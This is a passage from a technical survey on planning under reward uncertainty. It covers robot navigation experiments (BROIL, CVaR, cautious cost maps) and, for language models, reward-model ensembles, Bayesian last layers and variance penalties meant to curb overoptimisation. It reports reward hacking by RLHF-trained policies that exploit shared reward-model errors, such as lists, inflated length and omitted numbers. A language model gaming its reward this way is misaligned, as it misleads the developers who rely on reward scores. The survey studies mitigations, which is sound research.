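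The weights can also be combined before scoring. Most common choices of Φ are linear in the reward, so w_t equals Φ for a single blended reward that gives the tail samples extra weight. Each round is therefore a step of ordinary training against a blend, much like a round of Syed and Schapire's 2007 game. Syed and Schapire solved the whole planning problem in every round, whereas the policy-gradient method improves the policy slightly and then updates the blend.

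The published formula is more cautious than it should be because it gives the sample at the threshold its full weight, even when only part of that sample belongs in the tail. The CartPole test had seven equally likely rewards and q = 0.05, so the tail contained only part of the worst one. Taken literally, the formula gives that reward a weight of (1/7)/0.05, or about 2.9, where exact CVaR gives it 1. A λ of 0.5 then acts like a λ of about 0.26, so the designer gets a different balance from the one she asked for, though the robot still moves in a sensible direction.

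### The guarantee that training gives up

The linear program finds the best policy for its samples. The policy-gradient method is not guaranteed to, because the return is linear in the occupancies but depends on θ in a complicated way. Training can stop at a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different policy would be better.

Javed and colleagues saw this happen in a simple navigation task, where a robot's short route to its goal crossed a region with an uncertain reward. The region was worth +5 on average but had a 5% chance of being worth −500. The robot drove straight through it at high λ, partly avoided it at λ = 0.45, and almost entirely avoided it at low λ. But the policy trained at λ = 0, which considers only the tail, had a worse tail and a worse average than the policy trained at λ = 0.2. An exact solver could not produce this result. The researchers attribute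 it to sudden changes in which samples count as the tail. They also tried the entropic risk measure, a smooth alternative with the same form as the cautious effective reward in the first section, and got similar results.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, study a broader class of problems that includes planning for the worst reward in a set. They prove that alternating between finding a bad reward and improving the policy converges to a stationary point, where the slope is zero. The error after K rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. They guarantee convergence to a global optimum only if the robot can list the states, knows the transitions and optimises the occupancies directly, which are the conditions under which BROIL already works.

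Even the weaker theorem assumes that the objective is strongly concave in the uncertain quantity, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere. An ordinary return doesn't meet this assumption because it is linear in the reward. A designer could meet it by adding a curved term that discourages rewards far from her best guess. Liu and colleagues give a second algorithm that doesn't need the assumption, but it too guarantees only an approximate stationary point.

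### Twenty samples

Javed and colleagues also trained policies from human preferences, sampling the posterior with Bayesian REX, the fast sampler described in the previous section. In TrashBot, a robot collects rubbish in a white area and should avoid the grey border around it. The robot learned from three comparisons between pairs of demonstrations. In Reacher, a robot arm moves to a target. The arm learned from five comparisons in which it never entered a certain region, and then had to work when that region sometimes lay in the way.

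| What the policy learned from | TrashBot: rubbish collected | TrashBot: steps in grey border | Reacher: steps in uncertain region | Reacher: steps on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator's actions | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| The single most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| The mean of the posterior | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| The BROIL objective | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

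Caution surprisingly made TrashBot better at its task. The comparisons had left it unclear whether the robot should collect rubbish or stay in the white area. Both had about the same value under the mean reward, so a robot that planned with it had little reason to collect anything. But the white area had a negative value in some samples, and the robot had to collect rubbish to do well under those too. The BROIL policy also did better in Atari Boxing, where it scored 23.9 and none of the five alternatives scored above 1.7.

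Javed and colleagues report the best value of λ for TrashBot and Boxing, but a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't pick λ this way. The Reacher results come from three training runs, and the time on target varied so much between episodes that the difference between 94.5 and 102.0 means little. In an appendix table for TrashBot with the same amount of training, the BROIL robot spends 2.0 steps in the grey border instead of 0.1.

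Javed and colleagues also reduced 20,000 steps of the Markov chain to only 20 rewards. For TrashBot they set q to 0.05, and 5% of 20 samples is a single sample, so CVaR was the same as the minimum. CVaR also equaled the minimum in all three tests with a hand-written prior, because the worst reward alone filled the tail. Most of the evidence for this method therefore concerns a mixture of the mean and the maximin objective rather than CVaR as such. Twenty independent samples also have an 82% chance of missing every reward in a region with 1% of the posterior probability. With so few features, more samples would have added little computation.

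Javed and colleagues report no running times, but the step counts give a rough idea of how much computation training takes. TrashBot took 200,000 steps of experience, and Reacher and Boxing took about 3.2 million each. Each value of λ needs its own training run, so trying eight values takes eight times as much computation, as it does for a side-effect penalty. With the linear program, the designer can try eight values on a 3,600-state grid in about 16 minutes.

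The experiments don't include a fixed penalty. It would have been a strong competitor in Reacher, because the robot already had a feature for the uncertain region and a designer could have subtracted a constant for entering it. It's less clear that a penalty would have helped in TrashBot, where the robot's main problem was that it didn't know which of two familiar things the designer valued. Penalising disturbance or unfamiliar terrain doesn't resolve that.

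### Scoring a policy under every reward at once

Many policy-gradient methods also train a second network to predict the return from each state, which makes the updates less noisy. With N sampled rewards, the obvious extension is N predictions per state. If the rewards are linear in k features, successor features can replace them. These are feature counts that start from a given state and action:

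ψ(s,a) = φ(s,a) + γ E[ψ(s′,a′)]

where φ(s,a) lists the features of the current step and a′ is the policy's next action. This is the usual equation for a policy's Q-value with a vector of features in place of the reward, so the robot can learn ψ by the usual methods. The Q-value under sample i is then w_i·ψ(s,a).

The network needs k outputs regardless of the number of samples. With 64 features and 2,000 samples, it learns 64 numbers per state and action instead of 2,000, and each additional sample requires one more inner product. Javed and colleagues use a simple version of this idea, computing the demonstrator's average feature counts once and then multiplying them by every sampled weight vector.

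Successor features ψ describe a single policy, so the robot has to keep learning them as training changes the policy. They also don't give the best achievable return under each sampled reward, so minimax regret still requires N planning solves.

### Approximating the linear program

Another option is to keep the linear program but make it smaller. Brown and colleagues list approximate linear programming as future work but report no results, so its value for reward uncertainty remains untested.

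The dual program chooses a blend of the reward samples and a value v(s) for every state. Approximate linear programming writes v as a weighted sum of, say, 100 fixed functions and solves for their weights. For the robot with two boxes, this replaces 485,100 state values with 100 weights. The program still has 1.9 million constraints, one for each state-action pair, so in practice the solver uses only a sample of them.

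Limiting the possible values of v in this way can only raise the dual program's minimum. The result is therefore an upper bound on the return that the robot can guarantee, whereas a designer worried about lava would want a lower bound. Leaving out constraints can only lower the minimum, so a result computed with both shortcuts may be too high or too low. The robot should therefore evaluate the finished policy separately under the sampled rewards.

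### One cautious cost map

A robot driving outdoors must replan often, and its planner typically expects a single map that gives a cost for each place. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) reduce the posterior to one such map before the robot sets out. Their reward has one weight each for grass, mud and asphalt, and each weight can be −2, −1, 0 or 1. This gives 4³ = 64 possible rewards, few enough to compute the probability of each without a Markov chain.

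Ellis and colleagues then choose each terrain's weight separately. If the posterior for a weight is almost uniform, the robot uses the lowest possible value, and otherwise it uses the mean. They measure uniformity by entropy, scaled so that 1 means completely uniform, and set the threshold at 0.99. Like the per-step minimum in inverse reward design, this rule requires only one plan for each new map and ignores dependence between weights, but it is cautious only about terrains on which the demonstrations provide almost no information.

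A person drove a simulated robot along asphalt in an area without mud, and the robot then had to navigate three routes with mud. The table gives the share of time it spent in the mud, averaged over five runs. The "informed" prior favoured some terrains over others.

| Method | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy method, single reward | 31% | 17% | 90% |
| Ellis and colleagues, nearly uniform prior | 21% | 0% | 0% |
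| Ellis and colleagues, informed prior | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Avoiding the mud on route 2 made the path about 60% longer, while the other paths were of similar length to before.

The cautious rule did not affect these results. The highest entropy for any terrain was 0.981, just under the threshold, so the robot used the posterior mean for every weight. The mean was enough because the possible weights ran from −2 to 1 and the demonstrations had fixed asphalt at 1, which left unseen mud with an average of −0.69. The single-reward method had left mud at its starting value of 0, above grass at −0.30. With a threshold of 0.95 and the nearly uniform prior, the rule would have given both mud and grass a weight of −2, and the robot could not have distinguished them. The experiment is good evidence for using a posterior mean instead of an arbitrary default, but it doesn't test the cautious rule.

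Listing every reward also quickly becomes impractical. Ten terrains give about a million combinations, each needing its own planning pass during training. Ellis and colleagues suggest Markov chain Monte Carlo for larger problems, which brings back the computation that sampling requires.

### Searching a set of rewards instead of sampling

In much of the recent work on reward-robust reinforcement learning, the designer supplies one base reward and a limit on how far the true reward may be from it, and the robot plans for the worst reward within that limit. This avoids sampling from a posterior, but it also loses the information a posterior would provide about where the designer's reward is unreliable. If the limit is the same for every state, the robot allows for as much error in the reward for dirt, which Alice tested, as in the reward for lava, which she never considered.

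The computation shifts to the search for the worst reward. In Liu and colleagues' first algorithm, the robot takes several steps towards a worse reward before each improvement to the policy, and re-estimates the slope from simulated experience at every step. For ordinary returns it could skip most of this work, because the slope with respect to the reward is the policy's occupancy measure, which doesn't change while the robot adjusts only the reward.

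Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the search can also waste effort on different rewards that rank all policies the same way. For any function Φ of the state, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) can be added to the reward for moving from s to s′ without changing the ranking. Over a whole trajectory the additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. In theory the search should not move between such rewards, but noisy estimates make it drift among them. The researchers therefore replace each family of equivalent rewards with one representative.

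The choice of representative can bring back the zero-point problem from inverse reward design. In one example, the episode ends after one of two actions, whose rewards r₁ and r₂ can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both rewards could be 0, so every policy has a worst case of 0. One representative is (r₁ − r₂, 0), which makes the second action the safest choice. Another splits the difference equally between the two actions, which makes a coin toss the safest choice. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof that the worst case stays the same by requiring Φ to be zero at the start, so that the additions don't change any return. In practice, they enforce this condition with an extra term in training.

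Finding the representative of every reward in the search would take too much computation, so the method finds it only for the base reward and then trains the policy with a regulariser, a term that keeps the policy from becoming too extreme. This gives a lower bound on the worst-case return, so any error is on the cautious side. For some sets of rewards the bound is exact, including the set that corresponds to penalising the policy's divergence from a reference policy. In those cases a robot can prepare for the worst reward in the set without searching for it, and the only extra computation is a small learning step before each ordinary policy update.

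## Uncertain reward models for language models, 2023–2026

Developers who train chatbots from human preferences face Alice's problem on a larger scale. The reward model learns from people's comparisons of responses, which cover a tiny share of what the language model could write. Its scores for other kinds of responses are guesses, and training favours responses whose scores are too high. After a while, the responses get worse even as their scores keep rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

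Training usually maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y is a response, π is the policy (the language model in training), and π_ref is the model before this training began. The second term charges the policy for moving away from π_ref, at a rate β.

Here each prompt is a state and a complete response is a single action. The occupancy measure gives the probability of every response to every prompt, and the robust linear program would need a variable for each of these probabilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. The program is too large to write down, so most robust methods keep the usual training and change only the score.

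### Three rules for combining scores

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, which changed the scoring layer's initial weights and the order of the data. The disagreement between such models serves as an estimate of the spread of a reward posterior, with no guarantee that the estimate is accurate.

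If K members give a response the scores R₁ to R_K, with average R̄, the three rules are

mean: R̄

minimum: min over i of R_i

mean minus variance: R̄ − λ (1/K) Σ (R_i − R̄)²

Suppose four ensemble members score a response 2 and the fifth scores it −3. The mean is 1, the minimum is −3, and the variance is 4, so the variance rule with λ = 0.5 gives 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1. One member that scores a bad response far too high can raise the mean, so the mean isn't cautious. The minimum protects the policy as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response.

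Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters as their measure of true quality, because asking people would have been too expensive. Earlier work on overoptimisation had introduced this design. The gold model also labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models in the main runs had 44 million each.

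The first test used best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score. With n up to 12,500, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and up to about 75% when the labels were noisy. Only the mean rule overoptimised, and it did so only when the labels were noisy. Generating and scoring 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours.

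The second test trained the policy with PPO. The minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, and the resulting policy was noticeably worse. Ensembles of four reward models did better than ensembles of three, and adding a fifth usually helped little.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each five times. On a summarisation task, they used best-of-n sampling and counted how often a larger reward model preferred the result to the original policy's summary. An ensemble of five separately pretrained models won 90% of the time, an ensemble that differed only in the fine-tuning seed won 87.3%, and the average single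 model won 85.3%. Taking the minimum of an ensemble's rewards did worse overall than the other ways of combining them, and taking the plain mean was usually best or nearly best.

### What K members cost

An ensemble of K reward models learns from comparisons, as Bayesian REX does, so fitting each member takes one fine-tuning run and none of the planning solves that made earlier samplers slow. Robust training then takes only one planning solve, the policy's training run, but it has to keep all K reward models in memory and run each of them on every response.

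Memory is the tighter limit. Five reward models of 1.3 billion parameters each, the largest size Coste and colleagues tried, take 13 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) counts four models in memory for a standard form of PPO training, typically the policy, its frozen starting copy, the reward model and a critic that predicts returns. Going from one reward model to five raises the count to eight, which doubles the memory needed for weights if all the models are the same size.

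The increase in arithmetic is smaller. By a common rule of thumb, a network takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and 6 for each token it trains on. Suppose the policy and critic train on every batch four times, as in Coste and colleagues' PPO runs. Generating and scoring then take 8 operations per parameter for each token, and training takes 48, for a total of 56. Four more reward models add 8, or about 14%.

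An ensemble of separately pretrained reward models takes far more computation, because each member needs its own pretraining run. Few developers could do five such runs for a large model.

### Sharing the network

In a shared-backbone ensemble, one network turns the response into a vector of features, and each member is a head, a short list of weights on those features. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter model and used the lowest of their scores. The policy reached about the same gold score as with three separate reward models. The shared model needed one pass through the comparisons, while the separate models needed nine, three each.

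The heads can disagree only about what the shared features represent, as with the frozen layers in Bayesian REX. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) let members differ throughout the network. An adapter leaves a large weight matrix frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 parameters, compared with 16.8 million for a full copy. *Soft Specialists* (2026) points out that the extra memory grows with the number of members times the rank.

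Adapters save less arithmetic than memory. Each one changes the values that later layers receive, so every ensemble member still needs its own pass through most of the network. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) compared a 16-member adapter ensemble with 16 separate networks on classification tasks. The adapter ensemble needed about 14 times fewer parameters and 9 times less memory at inference. Inference was over 5 times faster, probably because the members ran as one batch, but training took about as long.

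*UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which adapters resisted reward hacking better than linear heads. But adapters alone may not be enough, since *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) reports poor results from training only adapters on a network that had never learned to predict rewards.

Weight averaging merges several trained reward models into one by averaging their parameters. Scoring then takes a single forward pass, but the developer still has to train each of the original models. Hahami and colleagues note that merging also removes the disagreement between models that a cautious rule requires.

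### A Bayesian last layer

A Bayesian last layer gives a variance without any ensemble. As in Bayesian REX, the reward is a weighted sum of learned features, θ·z, and only the weights θ are uncertain. Here z is the embedding, a vector of d numbers that the network computes from the prompt and response. *RewardUQ* (2026) starts from a normal prior and fits a normal distribution around the most probable weights, a method known as the Laplace approximation. The reward then has mean θ·z and variance

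σ² = zᵀH⁻¹z, with H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

where the sum runs over the comparisons, z⁺ is the embedding of the preferred response, z⁻ is that of the other one, and λ sets the strength of the prior.

In an example with two features and λ = 1, the responses in 99 comparisons differed by 1 in the first feature and never in the second, so H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. The reward of a response with z = (1, 0) has a standard deviation of 0.1, and that of a response with z = (0, 1) has a standard deviation of 1, the same as under the prior. The second feature is like Alice's lava because no comparison has tested it.

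Scoring a text takes one forward pass, plus on the order of d² operations to compute the variance. With d = 4,096, that is about 17 million multiplications. A forward pass through a network of 8 billion parameters takes about 4 trillion for a 500-token text, so the variance adds almost nothing. Building H from 62,000 stored pairs of embeddings takes about a quarter as much arithmetic as that forward pass.

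This version of H speeds up updates by omitting the weight that the exact formula gives each comparison. The weight is never above ¼, so omitting it makes the standard deviation at most about half its correct value wherever the data dominate. In the example, weights of ¼ would raise the standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2 but leave the one in the untested direction at 1, so a single scaling factor can't correct both.

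Other versions treat more of the network as uncertain. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) describes fitting a Laplace approximation over the adapter weights after ordinary reward training, then using its variance as a penalty.

### A penalty computed from the posterior

Hahami and colleagues derive how large such a penalty should be. For each response, let p be the posterior distribution of its reward r. An imaginary adversary may replace p with any distribution Q to make the reward low, but pays β for each unit of KL divergence between them. The robust reward is

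min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) }

The adversary's best choice is Q(r) ∝ p(r) exp(−r/β), which moves probability towards low rewards. Substituting it back gives the cautious effective reward from the first section, −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², then Q is also normal, with the same variance and a mean lower by σ²/β. The divergence between two normal distributions with equal variance is the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ², which is σ²/(2β²) here. The adversary therefore reaches

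(μ − σ²/β) + β · σ²/(2β²) = μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). With a Bayesian last layer, it needs one training run and one forward pass per response, about as much computation as a fixed side-effect penalty. Unlike a fixed penalty, the variance penalty is large only where the evidence leaves the reward uncertain. At β = 0.5, it subtracts 0.01 from the score of the response with the well-tested feature and 1 from the score of the other.

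The effect on the policy is larger than it appears from those numbers, because the optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). The reward penalty therefore multiplies the relative probability of the untested response by e⁻², or about 0.14, and that of the tested response by 0.98.

Hahami and colleagues present 1/(2β) as a principled default for λ, so that the designer doesn't have to search for a value. They use the same β for the adversary and for the policy's own KL penalty, but acknowledge that the two can differ. The default would have been extreme in Coste and colleagues' setting, since it gives λ = 50 at β = 0.01, while one of their PPO experiments used λ = 0.1.

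The normal approximation can also be too cautious or not cautious enough. For the scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3, the exact formula gives −1.4 at β = 1, while the variance rule gives −1, which isn't cautious enough. At β = 0.25 the exact value is −2.6, but the variance rule gives −7, far below the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the members' scores could justify a value below the minimum. With five members and λ = 50, the variance rule gives such a value whenever the standard deviation of their scores exceeds 0.04. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't test the default.

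The exact penalty depends on how the designer limits the adversary. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) sets a fixed limit on how far the adversary can shift the reward, instead of making larger shifts count against it, and the penalty becomes a multiple of a standard deviation. The paper measures uncertainty by how unusual a response's features are compared with those of responses the model produced before reinforcement learning.

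### A separate worst case for every response

Applying caution to each response separately differs from maximin planning, which applies it to the whole policy. For any response, the lowest score is no higher than the score from any particular member j. Averaging over the policy's responses gives E[min r_i] ≤ E[r_j] for every j, and therefore

E[min r_i] ≤ min E[r_i]

The left side is the response-level worst case, and the right side is the policy-level one. Suppose there are two equally common prompts and two reward models. A full answer to the first prompt scores 4 under model 1 and 0 under model 2, and these scores are reversed for the second prompt. A noncommittal answer always scores 1. Full answers average 2 under both models, so maximin planning selects them. The response-level minimum is 0 for every full answer, so a policy trained on it learns to be noncommittal. The response-level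 minimum is the language-model version of the per-step minimum in inverse reward design.

The Bayesian last layer has the same gap. Let z̄ be the average embedding of the policy's responses. The policy's average reward has variance z̄ᵀH⁻¹z̄, but the response-level rule uses the average of zᵀH⁻¹z, which is never smaller. For example, if half the responses have z = (0, 1) and half have z = (0, −1), each response's reward has variance 1, but the average reward has zero variance because any error that raises the score of one half lowers the score of the other by the same amount.

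Instead of using the response-level rule, designers could average each member's scores over a large batch and give extra weight to the members with the lowest averages, as Javed and colleagues' policy gradient does. This takes the same K forward passes, so designers don't need the response-level rule to save computation. The response-level rule is simpler, though, and may be preferable if a good answer to one person can't make up for a harmful answer to another.

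Both rules depend on the zero point, which comparisons don't fix. People compare only responses to the same prompt, so each member can add its own constant to all its scores for that prompt. If one member's constant is far below the others', the minimum is always that member's score. Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constants by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

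### Estimating a variance from five scores

An ensemble must also estimate σ² from very few scores. With K independent normal draws, the relative error of the estimated variance is √(2/(K−1)). Hahami and colleagues calculate an error of about 71% for K = 5. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 members.

With a five-member ensemble, 95% of variance estimates fall between 0.12 and 2.8 times the true value, so two responses with the same true variance could easily get estimates that differ several-fold. Best-of-n sampling makes this worse, because a response is more likely to be selected if the ensemble happens to underestimate its variance. Taking the minimum reward across the ensemble doesn't require a variance estimate, but five independent draws miss a region with 1% of the posterior probability about 95% of the time.

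The exact formula −β log E[exp(−r/β)] is no easier to estimate. Replacing the expectation with an average over a few ensemble members gives an estimate that is too high on average, and a single low score can dominate it if β is small. Hahami and colleagues therefore recommend the variance rule for small ensembles. A Bayesian last layer avoids this sampling error because its variance can be computed in closed form, although the result depends on the prior and the embedding.

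### Tests from 2025 and 2026

RewardUQ compares the Bayesian last layer with ensembles of small network heads, ensembles of adapters, and dropout, which scores a response several times with random parts of the network switched off. The reward models start from networks of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and are trained on three datasets that range from 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. RewardUQ ranks the methods by a score that rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalises confidence in wrong ones.

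The Bayesian last layer ranked highest in most settings but below the small heads on one dataset. Both did much better on a network already tuned to predict rewards than on a general one. Adapters and dropout depended less on the starting network but needed more computation, so the study tested them only on networks of up to 4 billion parameters. It didn't train any policy against the reward models, so it doesn't show which method best prevents overoptimisation.

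In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model to predict several quantiles of the rating a response would get. The distance between a low and a high quantile, adjusted using held-out data, measures the uncertainty. For each method they tested, they kept the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured how much of the variation in ratings the method predicted (R², where 1 is perfect).

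| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate, random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Ensemble of separate networks | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Pan and colleagues' quantile model | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

A method can score well on this measure by predicting ratings more accurately or by better identifying which predictions are reliable, and the scores don't distinguish the two. The quantiles describe how much ratings vary, not a posterior over reward functions. If annotators disagree about a response, the quantiles will stay spread out even with more data.

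During training, the method shrinks the influence of uncertain scores towards zero. A low but uncertain score therefore counts less against the policy, whereas a pessimistic rule would lower it further. The published formula divides the full width of the interval by a factor meant for half the width, which makes the estimated variance four times too large if the ratings are normally distributed. Pan and colleagues describe the overhead as negligible, which is plausible for a single network with a few extra outputs. However, their main experiments are all offline, and they leave broader tests in reinforcement learning to future work.

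*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar penalty to best-of-n sampling, subtracting a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each response's score before choosing one, and tests it on mathematics and reasoning problems. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines ensemble disagreement with annotator disagreement and reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, the largest reported effect. Those tests used discrete decision tasks and simulated robots rather than language models, so the figure is weak evidence about chatbots.

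### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found several kinds of reward hacking that no rule for combining scores could stop, because all the ensemble members made the same mistake. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's responses were lists, although lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and rejected responses in the human data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of the policy's summaries, while training for factual accuracy led it to write short summaries that left out numbers. Even separately pretrained members all scored these changes as improvements.

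Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this objection in mathematical form. Suppose each of K members has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The error of their mean then has variance

σ² (1/K + ρ(K−1)/K)

while the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the members' scores around their mean, is σ²(1−ρ)(K−1)/K. For five members, in units of σ²:

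| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Equivalent independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

As the errors of ensemble members become more alike, the mean of their predictions gets less reliable and the members disagree less. A penalty based on disagreement therefore shrinks when it should grow. Adding members doesn't help much, since averaging 100 members whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 reduces error only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

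Afrin and Shihab also bound how far best-of-n sampling can exploit the error. If the errors have light tails, the ensemble overrates the chosen response by at most √(2v log n) on average, apart from a constant for the prompt. For normal errors, v is the variance of the ensemble mean's error. With a correlation of 0.5 and 12,500 candidates, the bound is 3.4σ for five members and 3.1σ for an unlimited number. Five members with independent errors would lower it to 1.9σ. Another version of the bound covers search that adapts to earlier scores, as training does, but assumes that the errors stay well behaved throughout.

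No analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all ensemble members share. If every member overrates long responses by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if long responses were one point better.

One response to shared errors is to make the ensemble members more different. Pretraining them separately helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, but it takes the most compute and still left the errors above. Another is to keep the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy can move towards any error, shared or not. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the penalty works well alongside an ensemble, although it also restrains the policy where the scores are right. They suggest that future methods measure how far a response lies from the human comparisons. A Bayesian last layer does this to the extent that its embedding captures the difference.

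Afrin and Shihab use evidence from outside the ensemble to estimate the error that all its members share. A single outside judge isn't enough, because its own mistakes can't be told apart from the shared error. With two outside measures whose errors are independent, such as an exact checker and a separately built judge, the designer can estimate the shared error without this distortion. Independence is hard to arrange. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they replaced their evaluator, which had learned from the same comparisons as the ensemble, with a language model that hadn't seen them.
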